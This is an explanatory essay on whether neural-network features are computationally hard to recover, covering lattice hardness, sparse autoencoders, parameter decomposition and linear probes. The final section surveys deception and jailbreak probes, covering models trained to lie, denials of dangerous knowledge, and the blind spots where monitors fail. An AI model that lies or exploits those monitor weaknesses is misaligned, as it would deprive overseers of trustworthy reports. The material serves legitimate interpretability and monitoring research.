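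Ajtai's random problem is called short integer solution. In a tiny version, you get the numbers 3, 7 and 9 and have to multiply each by a small whole number, not all zero, so that the results add up to a multiple of 13. The coefficients −1, 1 and 1 work, since −3 + 7 + 9 = 13. In the real problem, a long column of random numbers replaces each number, and the same coefficients have to work in every row.

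As Chen, Liu and Zhandry explain, finding approximately shortest vectors in all lattices reduces to the short integer solution problem. The reduction starts with any lattice and some moderately short vectors in it, then uses random combinations and a little noise to produce an instance of short integer solution. This instance is almost uniformly random, whichever lattice it came from, so an algorithm that works on random instances will work on it, and the solution yields a shorter vector in the original lattice. Repeating the process gives shorter and shorter vectors, down to a limit. So if no efficient algorithm can find approximately shortest vectors in the worst lattices, none can solve random instances of short integer solution.

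In *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, Regev (2009) proved a similar result for learning with errors, the task of recovering secret numbers from random linear equations that contain small errors. His reduction uses a quantum computer. Both results are conditional, because the worst-case hardness of lattice problems is only a conjecture. They also depend on drawing the random problems from exactly the right distribution.

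### Hypotheses that fell in 2026

Several hardness hypotheses that researchers had relied on for decades were shown to be false in autumn 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two of them. The 3SUM hypothesis was that checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) hypothesis was that finding the distance between every two vertices of a graph with n vertices takes essentially n³ steps. Anthropic's model Claude discovered an algorithm that is faster than both bounds, and the two researchers improved it, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. If the constant factors were equal, the new 3SUM bound would save about 1% of the steps for a million numbers.

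The practical effect is therefore negligible. Earlier proofs had shown that certain restricted types of algorithm could not beat the textbook running times for these problems, but the new algorithm isn't of those types, so the proofs didn't rule it out. Much of the evidence for the planted clique conjecture also consists of lower bounds for restricted types of algorithm, though the types are broader and the conjecture would still hold after much larger improvements than these.

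Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic have also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0. The algorithms' exponent grows very slightly more slowly than n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 preserves many of the old lower bounds with a tiny loss in the exponent, including one for Hamiltonian cycles in planar graphs. The new algorithms don't contradict Feige's conjecture, which concerns polynomial time, because they are much slower than that. They also don't help with any actual formula. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, traced the constants in OpenAI's proof. For random 3-SAT near the point where solutions disappear, the proof guarantees no gain over trying every assignment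 until n has more than 500 billion binary digits.

Many encryption systems use structured lattices, whose algebraic regularities make the systems faster. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind in Ajtai's and Regev's reductions. Ryan explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the result applies when n is extremely large, while the deployed standards fix n at 256, 512 or 1,024. At those sizes, CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Still, the structure, which the best earlier attacks had largely ignored,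 turned out to be a weakness.

### From random graphs to trained networks

If these conjectures are true, a problem can be hard for every efficient algorithm even though nobody designed it to be. Whoever plants a clique picks its members at random and does nothing to disguise them, but the ordinary edges around them are enough to hide them. So we can't conclude that an efficient method for reading trained networks exists just because gradient descent isn't designed to hide anything.

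The hardness of these problems does not show that trained networks are hard to read in the same sense. In these problems, randomness hides the solution, and every edge or clause is random independently of the others. Training starts from random weights but then repeatedly adjusts them together in response to the same data. The resulting distribution over networks is too complicated for anyone to state in a form that would support a proof. An efficient reader might be able to exploit its regularities, as happened with the regularities of structured lattices.

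These examples are also a biased sample. Complexity theorists study planted clique because it seems hard, but many problems are easy on random inputs, such as finding Hamiltonian cycles in random graphs. Auditors can also experiment on a network, whereas someone looking for a planted clique gets only one fixed graph.

Deliberate obfuscation makes obscurity look hard to produce. *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes local mixing, a technique that tries to make a circuit unreadable without changing what it computes. It first rebuilds the circuit from reversible gates, which can also run backwards. One such gate flips the value on a wire depending on the values of two others. Applying it twice in a row does nothing, so you can insert pairs of these gates anywhere as padding. The method then closes off ways of misusing the circuit, adds further protective structure, shuffles the gates and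 repeatedly replaces small groups of them with different groups that have the same effect.

Local mixing makes a circuit larger. A circuit that adds two two-bit numbers has eight ordinary gates, while the reversible version has sixteen gates on fourteen wires before any padding or mixing. There is also no proof that breaking local mixing would solve a well-studied problem. Its designers hope to reach security through rounds of attack and repair, as the designers of hash functions did, and they accept a higher overhead in return. The essay calls this approach a "wild and risky bet" because many earlier attempts to hide the workings of a program have failed.

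This fits ARC's view that ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as exact as a cryptographic construction, especially since padding would use capacity that a network needs for its task.

Hiding a planted clique apparently takes no effort, but nothing in the graph has to find or use the clique afterward, whereas an obfuscated program must still produce the right outputs. Features in superposition fall somewhere between the two, because their directions may look nearly random but later layers still have to use them.

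## Whether features in superposition are hard to recover

Suppose a layer of a language model has 4,096 dimensions and stores a million features along overlapping directions. On any token only a few of the features are active, and the activation vector is roughly their sum:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, and aᵢ is that feature's strength on this token, which is nearly always zero. Anyone who has the model can collect as many of these vectors as they like. Recovering the features means working out the directions from the vectors, without knowing which features were active. Efficient methods for doing this exist under fairly broad conditions. Outside those conditions, the answer could be present in the data and still be out of reach of every efficient method, as with a planted clique. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether real models meet the conditions.

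### The instance, the distribution and the access

Anyone who claims that recovery is hard on average has to specify the problem first. An instance could be a list of activation vectors from one layer, and the answer would be the n directions in any order. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts recovery as complete even if the learned features are in a different order and include some unused entries.

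The distribution must describe how the feature directions are arranged, how many features are active at once, how strong they are and whether they occur independently. Nobody can write down this distribution for a trained network, so theorists use a substitute, usually one with nearly perpendicular directions and features that are active more or less independently.

How hard features are to recover depends just as much on the kind of access someone has. They might have only a stored list of activations, or they might be able to read the weights or put any vector into the layer and observe how the rest of the network responds. An auditor can normally do all of this, so a proof that recovery is hard from stored activations alone wouldn't settle whether it is hard for an auditor.

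### If you already have the directions

Even when the directions are known, finding which features are active in a given vector is hard in the worst case. B. K. Natarajan proved in 1995 that writing a vector as a sum of the fewest possible directions is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can always do it unless P = NP. For example, suppose there are 30 items and a list of triples of those items, and each triple becomes a direction with a 1 at its three items and 0 elsewhere. Writing the vector of thirty 1s as a sum of ten directions then means choosing ten triples that cover every item exactly once, which is an instance of a well-known NP-complete problem.

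The activations also have to determine which features are active and how strongly. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for this, based on the spark of a list of directions. The spark is the size of the smallest group in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two different descriptions with m or fewer active features, because subtracting one description from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions that equals zero. In the four-neuron superposition code, French plus music gives the same activations as dogs plus tax, so the spark is 4 and the condition guarantees a unique answer only for texts with a single active feature.

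Large layers are much more favourable. Among all the ways to write x as a sum of the directions, you can look for the one with the smallest total strength,

|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |aₙ|

which is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. If the directions overlap little enough and few features are active, the solution is exactly the true set of strengths. This is the central result of compressed sensing, which *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) traces to papers by Donoho, Elad, Candès and Tao in the 2000s.

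A classical result guarantees that the active features can be recovered if there are fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 of them, where μ is the largest overlap between any two feature directions. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, μ is about 0.11, so the guarantee covers only about five active features. That limit applies to even the worst possible combination of features, and analyses that use the randomness of the directions cover roughly two hundred.

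### Learning the directions as well

An auditor has to find the directions as well as the strengths, a problem called dictionary learning. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes this as conceptually harder than finding the strengths alone.

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed was the first efficient algorithm with a proof that it works. Their idea is easiest to see with two neurons and two features. Suppose neuron A's activation is the sum of the two features' strengths, and neuron B's is the first minus the second. On six texts, the numbers might be:

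| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Text 5 | Text 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Neuron B | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −4 |
| ½A + ½B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Half of A plus half of B is active on only two texts, because the second feature cancels out. Almost any other mixture is active on four. So you can find a feature by searching for the mixture of neurons that is zero most often. Spielman and colleagues again replace the count of nonzero values with their total size, which turns the search into a series of linear programs. For n features in n dimensions, they prove that this almost always recovers every feature if no more than about √n are active at once, which is about 64 when n = 4,096.

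The method doesn't extend to superposition because, with more features than neurons, generally no mixture of neurons isolates one feature. In 2013, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge and Ankur Moitra avoided this problem by comparing inputs with each other. If the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, two activation vectors that share an active feature tend to have a larger inner product than two that don't, so a large group of mutually similar vectors reveals a shared feature. This also works with up to about √d active features, ignoring some smaller factors. Boaz Barak, Jonathan Kelner and David Steurer then allowed many more active features, but their result requires the number of features to be at most a fixed multiple of the number of dimensions. Their algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps if the share of features that are active is a small constant, and polynomial time if that share shrinks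 like any fixed power of 1/n.

These results show that overlapping directions alone don't make recovery hard, which rules out the broadest version of the hardness claim. But the results depend on activations behaving like the theorists' random model.

### Recovery by asking questions

Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, drops most of the assumptions about data by giving the investigator more access. The setting is an unknown function

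f(x) = σ₁(v₁ · x) + σ₂(v₂ · x) + … + σₙ(vₙ · x)

where x is a vector of d numbers, each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, and each σᵢ is a curve that determines how the output responds to that feature. There can be far more features than dimensions. The investigator can choose any x and receives f(x), with an error of at most ε.

Liu assumes that no curve is steeper than L, that the sine of the angle between any two directions is at least γ, and, by convention, that each curve is zero at zero. The features don't have to be sparse, and the directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular. An algorithm can then approximate f to within a chosen ε′ for every x of length up to R. It also finds each direction whose curve differs from every straight line by at least ε′ somewhere between −R and R. It finds these directions up to sign, with an error of at most ε′. The algorithm can fail with a small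 probability δ, and its running time and number of queries are polynomial in d, n, L, R, 1/γ, 1/ε′ and log(1/δ).

The proof uses the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a combination of waves. The response to one feature changes only along v and is constant in every perpendicular direction, just as the height of a ploughed field changes only across the furrows. All the waves in this response therefore run along v. In the space of possible waves, each feature occupies one line through the origin, so n features occupy n lines.

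Searching this space cell by cell would take time exponential in d. Liu's algorithm instead fixes one coordinate at a time and discards every slice that contains almost none of the function's weight. It estimates the weight in each slice from the function's values at random pairs of points. With randomly chosen axes, the first two coordinates are almost always enough to tell the lines apart. After that, each candidate has at most one continuation, so the number of candidates stays manageable.

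Features with straight-line responses are an exception. If f contains v₁ · x + v₂ · x = (v₁ + v₂) · x, many other pairs of directions have the same sum, so no number of queries could tell the pairs apart. Curved responses remove this ambiguity, which Liu presents as a new reason for optimism about superposition.

Without this access, an investigator who receives only random examples of x and f(x) faces lower bounds exponential in the smaller of d and n, even for some simpler versions of the problem. These bounds are evidence of hardness but not a proof, because they apply only to statistical algorithms, a restricted class that also fails on some equations that elimination solves easily.

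The theorem's usefulness for language models is less clear. It requires the error ε to be below a polynomially small threshold, and a polynomial number of queries could still be impractically large. A whole transformer is also not a sum of this form, because each layer works on the results of the last. A plain MLP block with ReLU neurons does have this form, but its directions are the neurons' incoming weights, which anyone with the model can look up. The theorem is more useful for showing that, in principle, a large number of overlapping directions is not enough to rule out efficient recovery.

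### Sparse autoencoders

In practice, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE has a dictionary of directions D₁, D₂ and so on, usually many more than the layer has dimensions. From an activation vector x, it computes a strength for each entry and then a reconstruction:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …

Training adjusts all the vectors eᵢ and Dᵢ, together with the constants bᵢ and c, to reduce the average of

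|x − x̂|² + λ × (z₁|D₁| + z₂|D₂| + …)

The training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty that keeps most of the strengths at zero. Newer versions often drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths, a method called TopK.

The dictionary with the lowest loss doesn't always contain the true features. Suppose French and dogs have perpendicular directions and are both active with strength 1. Two dictionary entries, one for each feature, reconstruct the resulting vector perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single entry for "French text about dogs", halfway between them, also reconstructs it perfectly, with a penalty of 1.41λ. So if such texts are common enough, a dictionary with spare entries has a lower loss when it includes the combination, even if the model never uses it as a single feature.

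The first results were nonetheless impressive. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries. They found features for things like DNA sequences and Arabic script that no single neuron represented. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) did the same for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. Its largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, one of which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. Amplifying features changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted the features' descriptions.

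On average, fewer than 300 dictionary entries were active on each token, and they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's computations.

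### What the reconstruction loses

One way to test an SAE is to replace a model's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction of them. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features. When its reconstruction replaced the activations at just one point in the network, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

The researcher Lucius Bushnaq thinks that most SAEs do worse than this. He guesses in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that they typically preserve the equivalent of between a hundredth and a tenth of the training compute, although the conversion relies on extrapolated scaling laws. A more common score makes the damage look small. In an example from the discussion under the post, the intact model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 with the whole activation set to zero. By this score, the SAE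 has "recovered" 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, but a language model with a loss of 3 is far weaker than one with a loss of 2.

Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, and OpenAI suggested that a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. But *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), the technical paper on the same work, points out that a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to achieve. A better reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the added entries are the model's own features.

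### Different dictionaries from the same data

If an SAE recovered the true features, a second SAE trained from a different random start should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by matching each entry in one dictionary with its closest partner in another. They counted a pair as shared if the vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. For SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. On a smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Even with nine SAEs on that model, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret.

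The overlap shrank with larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. SAEs trained with the penalty in the formula above were also more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that we shouldn't treat its entries as the definitive list of what the model uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed reply so far, makes this look less damaging. The researchers trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features appeared in nearly all the runs or hardly any. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things, such as word fragments. Deleting them did much less damage than deleting stable features, even though the researchers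 deleted four times as many to allow for their lower activity.

The unstable features also lay in a similar region of the activation space from run to run, although each SAE divided that region differently. However, the region took up much of the space, with an effective dimension about 60% of the layer's. The 75% figure also comes from a smaller model and a smaller dictionary than those of the Llama SAEs, and Paulo and Belrose had found that the problem gets worse with size.

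Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Restricting an SAE to stable features may therefore reduce its reconstruction accuracy very little, at least for GPT-2.

### Interpretable features from random networks

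More worryingly, SAEs can produce interpretable features from networks that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained SAEs on their activations. A language model then described each feature, and the description was scored on how well it predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

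This is probably because text is already sparse and structured, and a random network preserves much of that structure. A feature that responds to a single word will get an excellent score whether or not the network has learned anything about the word. However, the trained models' features responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those of the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So SAEs on trained models do pick up something that training produced, but the usual scores don't measure it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same weakness in other interpretability methods, and takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

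In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE and left the trained language model unchanged. In one version, the dictionary's directions had to stay close to their random starting values. Across their restricted SAEs, the interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE, and the score on a test of editing the model's knowledge was 0.73, compared with 0.72. If a dictionary that has hardly moved from its random starting values does this well, a good score can't show that an SAE has found the model's features.

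They also ran a test in which the true features were known, which bears more directly on how hard features are to recover. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features and generated data in which 20 were active on average. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. Three other popular types of SAE recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although they explained about 67% of the variance.

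This layer was crowded. The quantity k × log(n/k), which determined the critical width in the toy model of Guo and colleagues, is about 100 here, as large as the number of dimensions. TopK succeeded on the same data, so the information was available and an efficient method could extract it. The other three methods failed because of their own limitations, so their failure is weak evidence about how hard the problem is.

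When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7–9%. All four mainly found the most frequent features. It isn't clear how much of this gap better methods could close. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is the SAE's encoder, which computes each strength in a single step. Compressed sensing instead solves an optimization problem for each vector, and the existing guarantees apply to those solutions.

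### Features that don't form one dictionary

Bushnaq's deeper objection would apply even to a perfect SAE. A model might store features for 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, each with its own meaning, such as size or furriness, so that "elephant" is a particular combination of the 50 attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants, while others read the furriness direction to work out whether someone with allergies will have problems.

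The model uses all 1,050 features, and each can be read with an inner product. But the activation vector equals both the sum of the active animal features and the sum of the attribute features, so adding the two sums would count everything twice. A dictionary of animals would make the allergy circuit look like a thousand small connections, and a dictionary of attributes would make the circuit for elephant facts look similarly scattered.

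One commenter replied that the attributes are the real units, because the model can't represent an elephant separately from an elephant's usual attributes. Bushnaq answered that the circuits for particular animals would still be very hard to recognize in terms of attributes. The example is hypothetical, and nobody knows how common such arrangements are. But SAEs assume that activations are a sparse sum of the features, and the example shows that this can be false even when every feature can be read linearly.

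### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq suggested starting from the computations and finding which directions they read and write. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to do this by splitting a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires that the parts add up to the original weights, that as few as possible are necessary on any given input, and that each is as simple as possible.

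*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied VPD, the version that Linsefors cites, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network estimates how necessary each piece is on each token.

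The training then tests these estimates by removing the pieces estimated to be unnecessary, wholly or partly, in many combinations. Some combinations are random, and an optimizer chooses others to do as much damage as possible. Suppose one piece adds 2 to an output and another subtracts 2. A test that only removed them together would treat both as unnecessary, because the output wouldn't change. VPD can also remove just one, which changes the output by 2, so it has to count both as necessary.

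About 10,000 pieces were in use across the model, and an average of 205 were necessary at each position. Most of the pieces were easy to interpret, and many of those in the attention modules spanned several heads. When the researchers varied the number of pieces available to VPD from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. Comparable methods based on activations used more entries when more were available, often by splitting one feature into several. VPD's stability is encouraging because it suggests that the number of pieces depends on the model and not just on the investigator's settings.

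VPD still loses a lot of the model's performance. If you run only the necessary pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did after 8–12% of its training. With random partial removals, the figure is 27%. For OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4, the figure was about 10%, even though the SAE replaced the activations at only one point. But GPT-4 is a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

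The decomposition also fails under a long enough search for bad combinations of its pieces. After 20 steps of optimization, the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's, a measure of how much they differ, was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, which means the predictions had essentially nothing in common. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness would be desirable, but a divergence this large shows that some of the supposedly unnecessary pieces still matter in combination.

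### Which assumptions might fail

Most of the evidence suggests that linear superposition does not by itself make features computationally hard to recover. Several efficient algorithms recover overlapping directions from sparse data, Liu's algorithm recovers them from queries without requiring sparsity, and an ordinary TopK SAE found nearly all of 3,200 directions in an artificial layer of 100 dimensions. Showing that the features of a trained network are hard to recover on average would require a much more specific argument.

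Real models could break the assumptions behind these results. Features in text are far from independent, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. Some features may also not be single directions. The modular-addition transformer represents numbers as positions on a circle. Shi and colleagues point out that circles can also arise when a layer compresses correlated one-dimensional features, so even a clear circle in the activations has more than one explanation. In all of these cases, an SAE still returns a dictionary, with nothing to indicate that the assumptions have failed.

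Most of these failures come from missing information rather than computational hardness. If two dictionaries explain the activations equally well, no amount of computing can tell you which one the model uses. You need other information, such as what happens when you change the activations or which directions the weights read. An auditor can get that information, but nobody has shown how to use it reliably on a large model. The recovery theorems also cover only the features of one layer or one sum of responses, so they leave open how hard it is to find the computations that connect those features across many layers.

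## Linear probes that read concepts from mixed neurons

A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover a layer's whole dictionary at once. Someone who only wants to know whether a text is in French can instead fit a linear probe to labelled examples, which takes much less work. The probe can work well even if every neuron in the layer responds to several things.

For a vector of activations x, a probe computes

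w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and answers "French" if the total is above zero. The usual training method, logistic regression, turns the total into a probability and adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. This is an easy problem for a computer, because the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Dictionary learning is harder because nobody knows which features were active on each text, and the labels supply that for the one feature that matters.

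### Reading French from three neurons

Suppose a layer has three neurons and four features, and the activations add up when several features are present:

| Feature | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Football | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron responds to three of the four features. But with the weights (½, ½, −½), French adds 1 to the weighted sum, rain adds ½, and dogs and football add 0. If b is −¾, the probe gives the right answer for all sixteen combinations of features. For example, an English text about dogs, football and rain produces the activations (2, 2, 3) and a sum of ½, below the ¾ needed to detect French. Neuron C doesn't respond to French, but the probe must include it to cancel out dogs and football.

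No linear probe can detect rain in this layer. A text with only the rain feature gives (1, 1, 1), halfway between (0, 0, 0) for a text with none of the features and (2, 2, 2) for a French text about dogs and football. A linear probe's output at the midpoint is the average of its outputs at the two ends, so it can't be above zero if both of those are below zero. The layer still contains the information, since no other combination of features gives (1, 1, 1), but only a nonlinear probe can read it.

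In a large layer, the weights don't have to cancel everything so exactly. Suppose French raises each of 10,000 neurons by 0.1, while everything else in the text moves each neuron up or down by about 1. A single neuron is almost useless for detecting French. In the sum of all the neurons, French contributes 1,000, while the other movements partly cancel and come to about 100. With a threshold of 500, the probe would make a mistake about once in 3.5 million texts.

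This cancelling works only for things unrelated to French. If most of the French training texts mention Paris, the probe will probably give some weight to Paris too, and may then respond to English texts about Paris.

### From sparse probes to working monitors

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited their probes to at most k neurons to see how many each feature needed. They tested more than 100 features in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, the models represented phrases such as "social security" by combining a few polysemantic neurons that each fired on many unrelated phrases. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader features, such as whether the text was Python code. On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models.

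Sparse autoencoders later seemed likely to produce better probes, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less able to learn accidental patterns. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. They used 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other sources for testing. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with harmful requests, and harmful-looking text with a harmless instruction such as "repeat this in capitals".

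An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. No single SAE feature could fit even the training prompts. About twenty together could, but they did distinctly worse on the new prompts. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority because of this and similar findings elsewhere.

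The SAE contributed to the probe's success, though. The team noticed from one of its features that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they corrected this before training the probe. Otherwise the probe might have learned to detect question marks. The team might also have found this flaw with simpler methods.

Deception is harder to probe for. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, had six models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, then trained probes to tell the arguments apart. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for ordinary models with 7 billion or more, and over 90% for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The researchers then repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. In the larger models, accuracy took up to about 100 rounds to fall to chance. A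 signal spread across so many directions is easy to find, but it may include many clues that merely accompany deception, such as the weakness of an argument for a wrong answer.

By 2026, companies were using probes on real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind the probes Google uses to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a separate Gemini classifier. They cost less than a ten-thousandth as much because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway.

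The plain linear probe averaged its readings over all the tokens in a prompt, and it missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Averaging dilutes a short attack in a long prompt: if the probe reads 10 on 100 tokens and 0 on another 900,000, the average is about 0.001. The chosen probe instead took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, and it missed 3% of the long attacks. It also passed the activations through a small neural network first, so it was no longer linear. It still missed 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe results to a Gemini classifier gave fewer errors than using the probe or the classifier alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

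Anthropic has had similar results with a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the probe was nearly as robust as separate classifier models. The classifiers' mistakes also overlapped less with the probe's than with each other's, which makes it useful to combine the probe with a classifier.

### What the labels teach

A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are all names of people who aren't politicians, the probe may learn to detect politics in general. If the negative examples are random words, it may learn to detect people.

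The most common way to train a deception probe is to show the model the same factual statement after two prompts, one asking it to pretend to be honest and the other to pretend to be deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes this way in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The wording of the two prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. The standard wording had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test datasets. Its AUROC was 0.374 on one dataset where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew, so the probe tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

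Probes trained on examples from the same dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations differ between lies and honest answers, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often fails to detect another.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which a model denies knowing the answers to dangerous questions after it has shown that it knows them. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. Many of the lies and honest denials use the same sentence, "I do not know the answer."

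To separate knowledge from wording, Al Zami and colleagues had Claude write 60 questions that the model being tested could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same denials after all of them. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction that distinguished lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Careful examples can therefore help a lot, but someone first had to notice that the wording was the problem.

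Probes also do worse on models trained to lie than on models told to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared the two using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed. A standard deception probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited the model. A probe that reads the activations when the model answers "did you lie?" had a smaller drop in balanced accuracy, from 0.81 to 0.65.

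The standard probe also failed when the researchers merely prompted a model to behave like some of the trained liars, so training can't fully explain the failure. Cooney and colleagues also found a calibration error in the 2025 study that introduced this type of probe. The study's best-known result was that the probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms, but the detection rate fell to 73.2% after they corrected the error.

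It is also hard to know which answers to label as lies. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models trained to hide something and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. If training changed such a model's belief, a probe that detects no lie is correct, but the test scores its answer as an error.

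A probe that is good at ranking lies above honest replies may still work poorly as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats whether an alarm is valid in deployment as a separate claim from what a probe can read. If one reply in 10,000 is a lie, a probe that catches every lie and flags 1% of honest replies will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one.

### Information that the model may not use

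A probe may also compute part of what researchers attribute to the model. With 4,000 examples in a layer of 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can nearly always fit any set of labels, even random ones. Testing on new examples reveals most of this overfitting, but not if the same words appear in both the training and test sets.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the effect. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. They then gave each distinct word a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. ELMo can't have learned tags that the researchers had just made up, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

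| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
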